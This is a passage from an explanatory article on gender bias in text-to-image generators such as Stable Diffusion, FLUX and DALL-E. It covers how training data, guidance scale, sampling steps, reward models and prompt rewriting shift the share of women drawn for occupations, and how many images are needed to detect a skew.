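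Esposito and colleagues varied skin tone rather than the share of women. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin, the share of such people in its output rose from 18% to 81%. When they used equal numbers of pictures of people with light, medium and dark skin, the shares in the output were 39%, 26% and 34%. The program that labelled skin tone was right only about 63% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a rise from 18% to 81% is still strong evidence that the training pictures can cause a skew.

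Nobody in these studies trained a large text-to-image model from scratch on captions with a controlled gender balance. The closest equivalent is *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for which a team at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion picture-text pairs each. Some models learned from the original data and others from a balanced version. To balance the data, the team dropped about 10% of the pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and neither gender was more likely to appear with a given occupation.

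In a later test, the team showed SigLIP, a newer model related to CLIP, one picture of a man and one of a woman, and had it choose which person held a given job. The table gives the gap between the two genders for the job where it was largest.

| Test pictures | Original training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
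| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, this fell to about 65%. Because changing the data reduced the association, the data must have caused part of it, but between 72% and 88% of the gap remained. The figures cover only the worst job, so the average improvement may have been larger or smaller.

The timing of the balanced data also mattered. Some of the CLIP models were trained on it only at the beginning and others only at the end. A model's general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures without people depended mainly on the most recent training data, even if that was just the final 10% of training. The link between gender and occupations changed more gradually, depending on how much of the training used balanced data. Brief fine-tuning may therefore correct a general male default more easily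 than the association of nurses with women.

### Associations that come through other words

A skew may survive balancing partly because models also learn about a job from the words and objects that appear with it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of male and female pilots. A cockpit looks like a machine, and if machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data, the model could still associate pilots with men.

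A simple formula shows the effect. Let $p$ be the share of women in pictures captioned with the job, $q$ the share in pictures that go with related words, and $k$ the weight that the model gives to those related words. The share it learns is then roughly

$$(1-k)\,p + k\,q$$

In an invented example where women are 50% of the pilots in the training pictures and 20% of the people in pictures of machines, and $k = 0.25$, the model would learn a share of 42.5% women for pilots. The weight $k$ should be larger for rare jobs, because the model has fewer pictures of those jobs to learn from.

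This could explain why some generators produce mostly women for "dentist", if the word picked up a skew from dental hygienists and assistants. The wider dataset has many such links. Girrbach and colleagues used a model to describe each person in LAION-400M, then looked for topics associated with particular groups. Auto racing and management were among the topics most closely tied to white men, and flowers and pregnancy were among those most closely tied to white women.

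Mansi and colleagues found more direct evidence that related words are linked inside a generator. When they retrained Stable Diffusion to change its associations for one concept, its associations for similar concepts changed too. Retraining is an artificial change, but ordinary training adjusts the same shared weights, so pictures of one job could affect how the model draws another.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the idea by also balancing gender across related objects such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the models' general tendency to favour one gender, as the explanation predicts, but the link between gender and occupations was stronger than when they balanced occupations alone. They suspect that the added requirements conflicted, since no selection of pairs could satisfy all of them at once. The experiment doesn't settle how much of a job's skew comes from related words.

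Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct pairings between a word and pictures of men or women. They suggest that future work could also adjust each word's gender skew to reflect the skew of words that often appear with it. If indirect association matters much, predictions made this way should account for noticeably more than 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

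## Whether the model exaggerates its training data

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, often seems to exaggerate the gender skew of its training pictures. Women appear in 23% of the training pictures whose captions mention a programmer, but make up at most 0.2% of the programmers the model draws. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar asked why a model trained to match its data would end up more skewed, and found that much of the apparent exaggeration comes from comparing the pictures with the wrong captions. Some exaggeration remains after a fairer comparison, and later studies suggest that part of what remains arises while the model generates a picture.

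### The measure and an example

For one job, let $G$ be the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures whose captions mention the job. The amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive $A$ means the generated pictures are further from an even split than the training pictures, and a negative $A$ means they are closer to it.

The paper opens with the example of an engineer. Women make up 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. But some training captions contain a gender indicator, such as "female", "he" or a first name. Women make up 40% of the pictures with such captions and 10% of the others. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" has no gender indicator, so it is closer to the captions without one. When the generated pictures are compared only with the training pictures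 that have those captions, $A = 40 - 40 = 0$, so the model reproduces the bias in those pictures without exaggerating it.

In the researchers' sample, women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training pictures and between 0% and 2.6% of those in the generated pictures, depending on the prompt. Before any correction, the amplification is 18 to 21 percentage points.

### Captions state gender when it is unexpected

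The captions for mechanics show why the two kinds of caption differ. Captions stated the mechanic's gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, but only 30% of those of male mechanics. Across all jobs, 59.5% of captions contained a gender indicator. Captions were less likely to state that a worker was a woman in jobs where women were common.

Leaving out captions with gender indicators therefore removes more women than men. Women make up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. If 32% of their pictures and 70% of the men's remain, the share of women falls to

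$$\frac{0.32 \times 17.6}{0.32 \times 17.6 + 0.70 \times 82.4} \approx 9\%$$

With the "face" prompt, 1.6% of the mechanics Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew were women. This amplifies the gender imbalance in the training data by 16 percentage points when the comparison uses all the captions, but by only about 7 when it uses only captions that don't mention gender.

This correction assumes that a picture captioned "female mechanic" has no effect on what the model draws for "a mechanic". The fine-tuning experiment by Esposito and colleagues suggests that such pictures do have an effect, though a weaker one. Excluding all of them may therefore make the model look more faithful to its training data than it is.

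### The test on 62 jobs

Seshadri and colleagues chose 62 jobs, including chief executive and dietitian, and put each into four prompts. They generated 500 pictures per job and prompt with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, or 124,000 per version. For comparison, they drew 500 random training pictures per job from the English part of LAION-5B. They used CLIP to label the gender of anyone who appeared alone with a visible face. Seven people checked 200 of the pictures, and CLIP's label matched the majority view for 98% of them.

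The researchers then replaced the random captions with ones more like the prompts. One selection excluded captions with gender indicators. Another used the 500 captions for each job that a sentence-comparison program rated closest to the prompt, which also removed some confusion about what a word means. Random captions for "president" mentioned the heads of a business association and of a basketball team's operations, while the model drew something like a president of the United States. The closest captions were also mainly about national leaders.

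The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

| Training captions used for comparison | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" | "A photo of… smiling" | "A photo of… at work" | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the job | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| No gender indicators | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
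| Most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
| Most similar, no gender indicators | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

(The four values in the last row average 4.2, not the reported 4.35, but the difference is too small to matter.) Amplification fell similarly in Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 12.07 to 3.59 points. About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts. The remainder is statistically distinguishable from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for "face" and "smiling".

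The "portrait" prompt produces many more men. Averaged over the 62 jobs, women make up 45% of the training pictures and 45% of the pictures from the "face" prompt, but only 29% of those from the "portrait" prompt. The amplification for "portrait" is therefore largely a general shift towards men, not an exaggeration of each job's stereotype. The researchers don't explain this shift. Training pictures with "portrait" in their captions may show men more often, in which case the model would be copying its data here too.

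### Jobs that the averages leave out

The averages exclude jobs for which the training pictures show mostly one gender and the generated pictures mostly the other. With the "face" prompt, this removes 14 of the 62 jobs. For instance, women appear in 30% of the training pictures of surgeons but in 82.5% of those generated from that prompt. For graphic designers, the share of women fell from 53% to 12%.

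These exclusions affect what the result means. Applying the formula for $A$ to all 62 jobs gives about 10.8 points with the "face" prompt, close to the reported 10.24. But the average move towards the gender already more common in a job's training pictures is only about 1 point, because large moves in the other direction nearly cancel the rest. Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures were clearly more one-sided than its training data, but they didn't always favour the same gender.

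The 30% for surgeons is also well above the 19% expected from the losses in image search and the CLIP filter. A shortage of women in pictures captioned "surgeon" therefore probably does not fully explain why most newer generators draw two or fewer women in every 100 surgeons. It could if nearly all the captions for women surgeons state their gender, or if the newer training data are much more one-sided than LAION.

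### Training captions as prompts

The most direct way to remove the mismatch is to prompt the model with the training captions. Seshadri and colleagues generated ten pictures from each caption in their original sample and compared them with the captions' original pictures. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

Most of the captions behind that figure state the person's gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time, so the captions without gender indicators are a better test. For those, the amplification was 2.05 points. Even these captions often contain clues to gender that an ordinary prompt lacks, such as "muscular bearded" before "athlete". The model had also seen them in training and may follow them more closely than new ones. The researchers therefore treat the result as a lower bound. Both figures differ significantly from zero, so a little amplification remains even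 when the prompts are identical to the training captions.

### Later work

These results apply to two early versions of Stable Diffusion, English prompts and one dataset. Newer models are hard to test this way without access to their training data. The strong correlation between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion's pictures fits the finding that the model largely follows its data, but doesn't rule out amplification.

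Later researchers have built on the paper more than they have tested it. Roos and colleagues accept its argument and warn that many claims of amplification rest on comparing a model's pictures with the workforce rather than with its training data. They decided against estimating the share of men among lawyers in LAION-5B because the method is so laborious. They also cite an experiment in which a diffusion model trained on pictures of birds did exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Captions about gender can't explain that result, so something in the model or in the way it generates pictures must be able to amplify an imbalance.

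### Guidance

The likeliest cause is guidance, a technique that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, describe the version that most text-to-image models use. During training, the program leaves out the caption at random, for example for one picture in ten, so that the same network learns to remove noise both with and without a text. When the model generates a picture, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

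$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $c$ the encoded prompt and $w$ the strength of the guidance. At $w = 0$, the model uses only the prediction made with the prompt. A larger $w$ pushes the picture further from what the model would draw without a prompt. Most software shows users the guidance scale, which is $1+w$, so a scale of 1 means no guidance.

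In theory, guidance multiplies the probability of each picture by $p(c \mid x)^w$, where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt belongs to the picture $x$. For the prompt "a doctor", this makes pictures that clearly show a doctor more common and ambiguous ones rarer. If the model draws men more often for this prompt than it does without a prompt, a male face is a clue that the picture shows a doctor, so guidance favours pictures of men.

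Suppose that gender were the only clue. Let $p$ be the share of women that the model draws for a job without guidance, $u$ the share it draws without a prompt, and $g$ the share with guidance. Then

$$\log\frac{g}{1-g} = (1+w)\log\frac{p}{1-p} - w\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

With $p = 20\%$, $u = 50\%$ and $w = 1$, the odds of a woman fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, and the share of women falls from 20% to about 6%. The same kind of curve, here with a slope of $1+w$, can describe a male default combined with exaggerated stereotypes.

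The formula greatly overstates the effect in practice. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would reduce a 20% share of women to almost zero. Real pictures contain many other clues, such as a white coat or a stethoscope, and if these are equally clear in pictures of men and women, guidance favours either one less strongly. The actual procedure also doesn't sample exactly from the distribution in the formula.

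Ho and Salimans measured the loss of variety on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of animals and objects. They used the FID score, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from the real ones, so lower is better. Their model for small pictures scored 1.8 without guidance and 26.2 with strong guidance ($w = 4$), although a classifier recognised the individual pictures much more confidently at that strength. A little guidance ($w = 0.1$) improved both measures. Strong guidance thus makes individual pictures clearer but makes the set as a whole less representative of the data. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows a similar effect in a simple two-dimensional example, where guidance removes outliers and gathers the samples in the centre of the data. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where the data already underrepresent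 some groups.

### How much guidance changes the gender balance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured this directly. They divided the bias at scale $s$ into two parts:

$$Q_s - T = (Q_s - Q_{\text{ref}}) + (Q_{\text{ref}} - T)$$

$Q_s$ is the share of women at that scale, and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the share at a reference scale, which for an ordinary model means no guidance. $T$ is the target, which may be the share in the training data or an even split. The first part comes from guidance and the second from the model.

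In one study, researchers generated pictures of 33 jobs at five guidance scales. The difference between a job's highest and lowest share of women across those scales averaged 15.9 percentage points with FLUX.2 and about 10 with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Most of the change occurred at low scales, so a user who adjusts an already high setting may notice little difference. The effect can be larger when gender is closely tied to the requested feature. In a model trained on celebrities' faces, a related form of guidance changed the share of women among people with blond hair by 39 percentage points.

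For 25 of the jobs, the researchers also checked whether raising the scale exaggerated the gender majority found in the American workforce. They used four prompts per job.

| Model | Majority enlarged, jobs mostly done by men | Average increase | Majority enlarged, jobs mostly done by women | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.0% of cases | 8.4 points | 70.8% of cases | 5.2 points |
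| FLUX.2 | 96.2% of cases | 18.2 points | 39.6% of cases | 13.1 points |

The average increases cover only the cases in which the majority grew. With about 50 cases in each group, chance could easily explain the difference between 75.0% and 70.8%, but the difference for FLUX.2 is far too large to be explained by chance.

Kim and colleagues attribute the lopsided effect to the prediction without a prompt. If the model draws mostly women when it has no text to follow, guiding pictures away from that prediction moves them towards men. The formula above implies that guidance leaves a job unchanged only when its share of women equals $u$. In the experiments, the share that stayed unchanged was 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 63% for FLUX.2, so a job with 55% women would move towards men even though women are the majority.

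The researchers tested this explanation by changing the encoding of the empty prompt so that it leaned more towards men. The unchanged share moved to 52% and 50%, and the effect became less lopsided in both models. They altered only this part of the guidance, so the test is good evidence that the encoding causes some of the shift. The encoding may also help explain why Girrbach and colleagues found that generators enlarge men's majorities more often than women's.

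Seshadri and colleagues did not vary the guidance, so the 4.35 points left after their corrections may come partly from guidance, partly from remaining differences between captions and prompts, and partly from the text encoder, whose training data are private.

### The number of steps

Roos and colleagues found that other settings can also affect whether the same trained model reduces or amplifies a bias. They trained small models on data with a known skew, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The models produced a smaller share of typical pictures, such as young women and old men, than the data contained when guidance was weak and steps were few, and a larger share when guidance was strong.

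They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps it took to remove the noise. As the number rose from 6 to 250, the share of men grew from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell by about three quarters. They generated several hundred to several thousand pictures at each setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A score for picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising.

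The researchers suspect that using few steps causes early errors that push some pictures towards rarer outcomes. If so, using many small steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned, while using few steps hides part of the model's skew. An audit should therefore report the guidance scale and the number of steps along with the prompt.

### Tuning on attractive or preferred pictures

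Developers often train a model further on pictures that people are expected to like. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more of this training than 1.4, on the LAION-Aesthetics pictures, but the extra training had no consistent effect on the share of women the model drew. In the results from Seshadri and colleagues, the average share rose by about 3 points from 1.4 to 1.5 with the "face" prompt and fell by about 4 with the "smiling" prompt. Taylor and colleagues found that the highest-scoring pictures in LAION-Aesthetics more often have captions that mention women, which might have led one to expect a rise with both prompts.

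Many newer models learn from a reward model, a program that predicts which picture a person would prefer. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs. Even among the photographs, they tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, including when they were asked to judge only image quality. Four of the five reward models tested had a similar preference. When the researchers used such models to steer image generation, the faces became younger and more feminine.

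With prompts about jobs, the shift can go the other way. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, searched for starting noises that made a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor" produce a person of a particular gender and race. They then adjusted the noise to raise the score from a reward model, without changing the generator. More than 39% of the pictures of women turned into pictures of men when the score came from ImageReward, and more than 26% did when it came from CLIP.

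The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In Mannering and colleagues' test, attractiveness was the strongest influence on the score for every preference model except ImageReward, and CLIP gave higher scores to more masculine faces. A job title also changes what a reward model favours. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models tended to score men higher in jobs mostly done by men and women higher in jobs mostly done by women. Men also scored higher in many jobs done mostly by women, but the reverse was not true. The differences were smaller when the pictures showed uniforms and workplaces.

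Adjusting the noise is a severe test, and its percentages don't measure how much preference tuning has changed any released model. The researchers had to search for the starting noises, so some pictures might have changed back to the usual gender after any disturbance. The score differences are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this procedure. They suggest that a developer who selects or trains on the highest-scoring pictures would usually strengthen the link between a job and its usual gender.

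### A faithful copy and an acceptable result

Whether a model copies its data is a factual question, but judging whether its pictures are acceptable requires choosing a standard. In the engineer example, a model with no amplification draws 10% women. A model that drew 50% would copy the data poorly, with $A = -40$ against the captions without gender indicators, but a developer who wanted an even split would prefer it.

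Even if a model reproduces its training data perfectly, its pictures depend on how people wrote the captions. If a developer deleted every gender indicator from the engineer captions, all the pictures would count towards the plain word "engineer", and such a model would draw 25% women instead of 10% from the same training pictures. For this reason, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. The developer would have to leave gender in some captions, though, or the model might no longer respond correctly to "a female engineer".

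One common standard for judging bias is whether the share of women in an occupation matches the real workforce. The training sample roughly meets it for nurses, since 88.8% of them were women, compared with 87% of American registered nurses. Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not meet it, because it drew only women with all four prompts.

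## Why several images at once make the skew visible

Someone who prompts Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a nurse and gets a woman has no reason to suspect that the model never draws men as nurses. Most nurses are women, so a model that matched the workforce would usually draw a woman too. Several pictures from the same prompt show more, because they are a small sample of what the model draws for it. How much they show depends on how many there are, how large the skew is and whether they are independent of one another.

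### One doctor, four doctors

In Bloomberg's audit, women made up 7% of the doctors drawn by Stable Diffusion, compared with 39% of American doctors. A single picture of a doctor would show a man with probability 0.93 if the model had this skew, and 0.61 if it matched the workforce. One picture of a man is therefore very weak evidence of skew, since it favours the skewed model by about 1.5 to 1 (0.93/0.61).

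If the pictures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and $n$ men in a row favour the skewed model by $(0.93/0.61)^n$ to 1.

| Pictures, all of men | Probability with 7% women | Probability with 39% women | Probability with 50% women | Odds for 7% over 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 61% | 50% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 14% | 6% | 5.4 to 1 |
| 8 | 56% | 2% | 0.4% | 29 to 1 |

A user who at first thinks the model is equally likely to be skewed or to match the workforce should raise the chance that it is skewed to 60% after one picture of a man, 84% after four in a row and 97% after eight. Four pictures of men justify suspicion, but a model that matches the workforce would still produce four in a row about once in seven tries.

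A picture of a woman is stronger evidence than a picture of a man, because the skewed model rarely draws women. A model that matches the workforce draws them 5.6 times as often (0.39/0.07). A grid with three men and one woman is therefore slight evidence for the model that matches the workforce, by 1.6 to 1. The skewed model puts at least one woman in a quarter of its grids, so many users who see only one grid would get the wrong impression.

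Comparing two jobs makes a stereotype easier to see. If a model draws men and women equally often for both jobs, the chance that four images of doctors all show men and four images of nurses all show women is 1 in 256. If it matches the workforce, where 39% of doctors and 87% of nurses are women, the chance is about 8%. A model that drew women in 7% of its doctor images and all of its nurse images would produce this result 75% of the time.

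These probabilities apply to grids that nobody has selected. People who post grids on social media probably choose striking ones, which any model sometimes produces. If a model matched the gender balance of the medical workforce, nearly 1,400 of every 10,000 grids of doctors would show only men.

### Why a mild skew takes many more pictures

A grid of four works reasonably well for doctors because 7% is so far from 39%. For smaller gaps, one can estimate the number of pictures needed to detect a difference between a baseline share $p_0$ and a model's true share $p_1$:

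$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The two constants set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. The table uses the workforce share of 39% as the baseline.

| Women among the model's doctors | Chance that four pictures all show men | Pictures needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 75% | about 13 |
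| 20% | 41% | about 46 |
| 30% | 24% | about 220 |
| 35% | 18% | about 1,150 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pictures. Girrbach and colleagues generated 200 pictures per prompt from each model, which is almost enough to detect a gap of nine points for one job but far too few for a gap of four. Users would not notice either gap from a few grids, but they could notice extreme cases, such as the generators that produced no women among 100 surgeons.

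### When the pictures are not independent

The calculation assumes that, for a given model and prompt, the gender of the person in one picture doesn't affect the gender of the person in the next. This is reasonable when each picture starts from its own random noise, which is the default in Midjourney, according to Midjourney's *Seeds*. Repeating a prompt with the same seed reuses the same noise, so it adds almost no information.

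The assumption can also fail when a service rewrites the prompt. A rewriter might turn "a doctor" into "a woman doctor" for 39% of requests and "a male doctor" for the rest. If the service uses one rewritten prompt for the whole grid, all four pictures will show the same gender, so they provide no more information about gender than one picture would. The service will show four men in 61% of its grids, even though its doctors match the workforce overall.

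Partial dependence weakens the evidence less. Let $m$ be the share of men, and suppose that with probability $\rho$ all four pictures share one randomly chosen gender, while otherwise they are independent. The chance of four men is

$$\rho\,m + (1-\rho)\,m^4$$

With an invented $\rho$ of 0.3, the model that matches the workforce produces four images of men 28% of the time, and the skewed model does so 80% of the time. The odds in favour of the skewed model fall from 5.4:1 to 2.9:1.

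Outsiders can sometimes check whether the pictures in a set shared a prompt. In OpenAI's *Create image*, a reference page for developers, the sample response has a field for a revised prompt in the picture's own entry, so the format could hold a different prompt for each picture. The sample contains only one picture, however, so it doesn't show whether prompts differ within a set.

Dependence between the images in a grid can also hide a skew. If a system put two men and two women in every grid of doctors, no grid would look one-sided, even if the system drew a man nearly every time someone asked for a single doctor.

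### How many pictures the products show

The early commercial generators showed several pictures by default. When OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a wider public in July 2022, each prompt returned four images, according to *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Midjourney still works this way, and new users can expect "a set of four images", according to its *Getting Started Guide*. But Midjourney also offers personal profiles that adapt pictures to a user's taste, and its *Documentation* lists a "chaos" setting that adds variety. A set of images made with either is a sample of what that user's settings produce, which may differ from what the default produces.

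ChatGPT now normally returns one picture. OpenAI's current help page, *Images in ChatGPT*, says a prompt produces "the image you described". Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products also get one image unless they ask for more, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* doesn't specify a number, but it also refers to generating "an image".

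ChatGPT can also produce sets of images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* reports that the version OpenAI released in April 2026 could make up to eight images from one prompt, but only for paying users in "thinking" mode. However, OpenAI designed these sets for comics and similar projects. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) quotes the company's promise of "character and object continuity" across the set. If the same doctor appears in all eight pictures, they count as only one sample of the model's output. A user could ask for eight different doctors instead, but the word "different" might change the gender balance.

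The move to single pictures matters because people create more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and OpenAI's image models for developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Most users see only their own images, and OpenAI doesn't publish the overall gender balance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how well safeguards stop sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures, but not how often the model draws men and women.

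### What viewers notice

Viewers may not notice a skew that is visible in a grid, or they may notice it and not mind. To test how far people's judgements agree with bias metrics, Klassert and colleagues built a website, also called BAFIS, where visitors compared two generators. Visitors saw a prompt and up to four pictures from each model, then voted on which model did better on bias, image quality and fit with the prompt. They could also choose "tie" or "both are bad". Over one month, the site collected 459 comparisons, 251 of them with English prompts.

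The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model's rating rises when it wins, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. The table shows the more stable version of each model's bias rating for English prompts, next to the share of faces it drew that were white. A higher bias rating is better.

| Model | Bias rating from voters | White faces |
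|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6.1 | 1061 | 70% |
| DALL-E 3 | 1050 | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1033 | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 954 | 87% |
| Playground v2.5 | 902 | 91% |

Klassert and colleagues conclude that the metrics only partly match the voters' rankings. DALL-E 3 had the most even gender balance and ranked first when both languages were combined, but Midjourney ranked first in English. Midjourney's 11-point lead in English is weak evidence of a disagreement, because it means Midjourney would win only about 52% of comparisons with DALL-E 3. With 251 comparisons spread over ten pairs of models, chance could easily produce such a lead.

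FLUX.1-dev drew almost as many men as women when a plain English prompt named the job, yet voters rated it well below the first three models. This is most likely because each vote on bias covered both gender and ethnicity. The two lowest-rated models also drew the most white faces, so voters may have reacted more to race than to gender, though five models are too few to establish this.

The standard voters applied is also unclear. Klassert and colleagues define bias as how the people shown compare with "existing societal expectations". A voter who expects plumbers to be men could therefore consider four male plumbers unbiased. Chance also adds noise, since even a model that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would show four people of the same gender in one set out of eight.

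Interviews suggest that people's expectations strongly affect how they judge generated pictures. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to describe or sketch what they imagined for a prompt before seeing pictures from three generators. Participants also chose between pictures from the original prompts and from versions rewritten to avoid stereotypes. They learned only at the end that the pictures were AI-generated. They valued inclusive pictures but often found the stereotypical ones closer to what they expected. The group was small and came from Reddit, and the prompts covered nationalities and personal traits as well as jobs, so the study can't show how often people overlook a gender skew.

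People find more bias when they are looking for it. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched 11 people test Stable Diffusion through an interface that produced eight images per prompt. Ten had never used an image generator. The researchers showed them examples of harmful pictures, and later let them place the results of two prompts side by side. All 11 found this helpful. One participant said that bias was easier to spot in pictures of familiar occupations.

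The researchers then built a tool with side-by-side comparison and had 45 people use it for three weeks. They conclude that it helped people detect biases they might otherwise have overlooked. But the tool also let users see and discuss one another's findings, so the comparison may explain only part of this effect.

OpenAI's evaluation of DALL-E 2 suggests that people notice a large change. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that after OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter", users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The company also says that biased images flagged by early users helped it design the change. Those users may have noticed the bias partly because DALL-E 2 showed several pictures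 at a time, but OpenAI doesn't say how they found it.

Viewers may also mistake a one-sided set of images for evidence about the job instead of the model. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, participants looked at six AI-generated pictures and answered questions about each one. In the study of gender, one group saw only men and another saw three men and three women. Across four questions, some about race, the one-sided sets increased participants' bias on three and had no significant effect on the fourth. The more varied sets reduced bias on all four. Image search results can similarly shift beliefs about occupations.

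### One answer from a chatbot

A chatbot usually gives each user one answer, so a skew is as hard to notice as it is for someone who asks for a single picture. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot for a short story about a doctor, and the doctor is a woman in 7% of the stories. About 930 people read about a man and 70 about a woman, and none has much reason to suspect a pattern. Anyone who collected all 1,000 stories could estimate the share of women to within about 1.6 percentage points.

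The company that runs a chatbot could look for this skew in its records, while outsiders have to send the same prompt many times. They should start a new conversation each time, because a chatbot's earlier answers become part of the text it works from. If its first story has a male doctor, the doctor in the next story may be a man for consistency or a woman for variety.

The setting that controls how a program picks words also affects how strong a bias looks. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program normally picks at random according to those probabilities. If the program always takes the most likely word instead, a model that gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% will write "he" every time the prompt is repeated, which makes a mild preference look absolute.

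Text is also harder to compare at a glance. A person can look over four faces in a grid in a second or two, but has to read four stories to find the pronouns. A story can also leave out the doctor's gender, so an audit of text needs a third category and has to report how many stories fall into it.

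## How developers change the gender balance of generated images

If an image generator rarely draws doctors as women, its developer can change that in several ways. Reweighting the training pictures, as OpenAI did after filtering them, requires access to the data and more training. With a finished model, a developer can rewrite the user's prompt, steer the model as it turns noise into a picture, or train it further towards a chosen balance. All three methods have changed the share of women considerably in tests, but they have also overshot the target or produced pictures that users didn't ask for.

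### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest kind of rewriting adds a gender to prompts that lack one. Suppose a model draws women in a share $m$ of its pictures of doctors, and a rewriter adds "woman" to a random fraction $a$ of the requests. If the model always follows the added word, the share of women becomes

$$a + (1-a)\,m$$

The rewriter would have to change about 34% of requests to raise the share of women from the 7% in Bloomberg's audit to the 39% in the American medical profession at the time.

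OpenAI may have done something like this in July 2022, when it announced a new technique to make DALL-E 2's images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The technique applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI did not explain how it worked, except to say that it worked "at the system level". According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that the system was secretly adding words such as "male", "female" or "Black" to their prompts at random. That would fit the announcement, since such words are needed only where the prompt leaves race or gender open.

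In October 2023, OpenAI openly described how prompts were rewritten for DALL-E 3. ChatGPT turned a vague request into a detailed prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people.

OpenAI scored how well several versions of the rewriting met its guidelines. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewrite by a specially trained language model raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step because it added delay and complexity. The scores are useful only for comparing the versions. They rate the whole rewriting process and don't measure the share of women in the pictures.

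Rewriting prompts can also change a picture in ways the user did not want. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for tiny potato kings in a kingdom of potatoes needed no humans, but the rewriter added human diversity by including a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles.

### Asking for diversity

Users can also add an instruction themselves. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* with five models and five roles. They compared short prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with longer versions that also told the model to show a single person, ensure diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch", and avoid stereotypes. The researchers generated ten pictures with each version, and at least two people labelled every picture.

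| Women without → with the instruction | Chief executive | Software engineer | Athlete | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 90% → 71% | 70% → 60% | 30% → 29% |
| Imagen 4.0 (Google) | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 40% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 40% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 40% → 22% | 90% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| SDXL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
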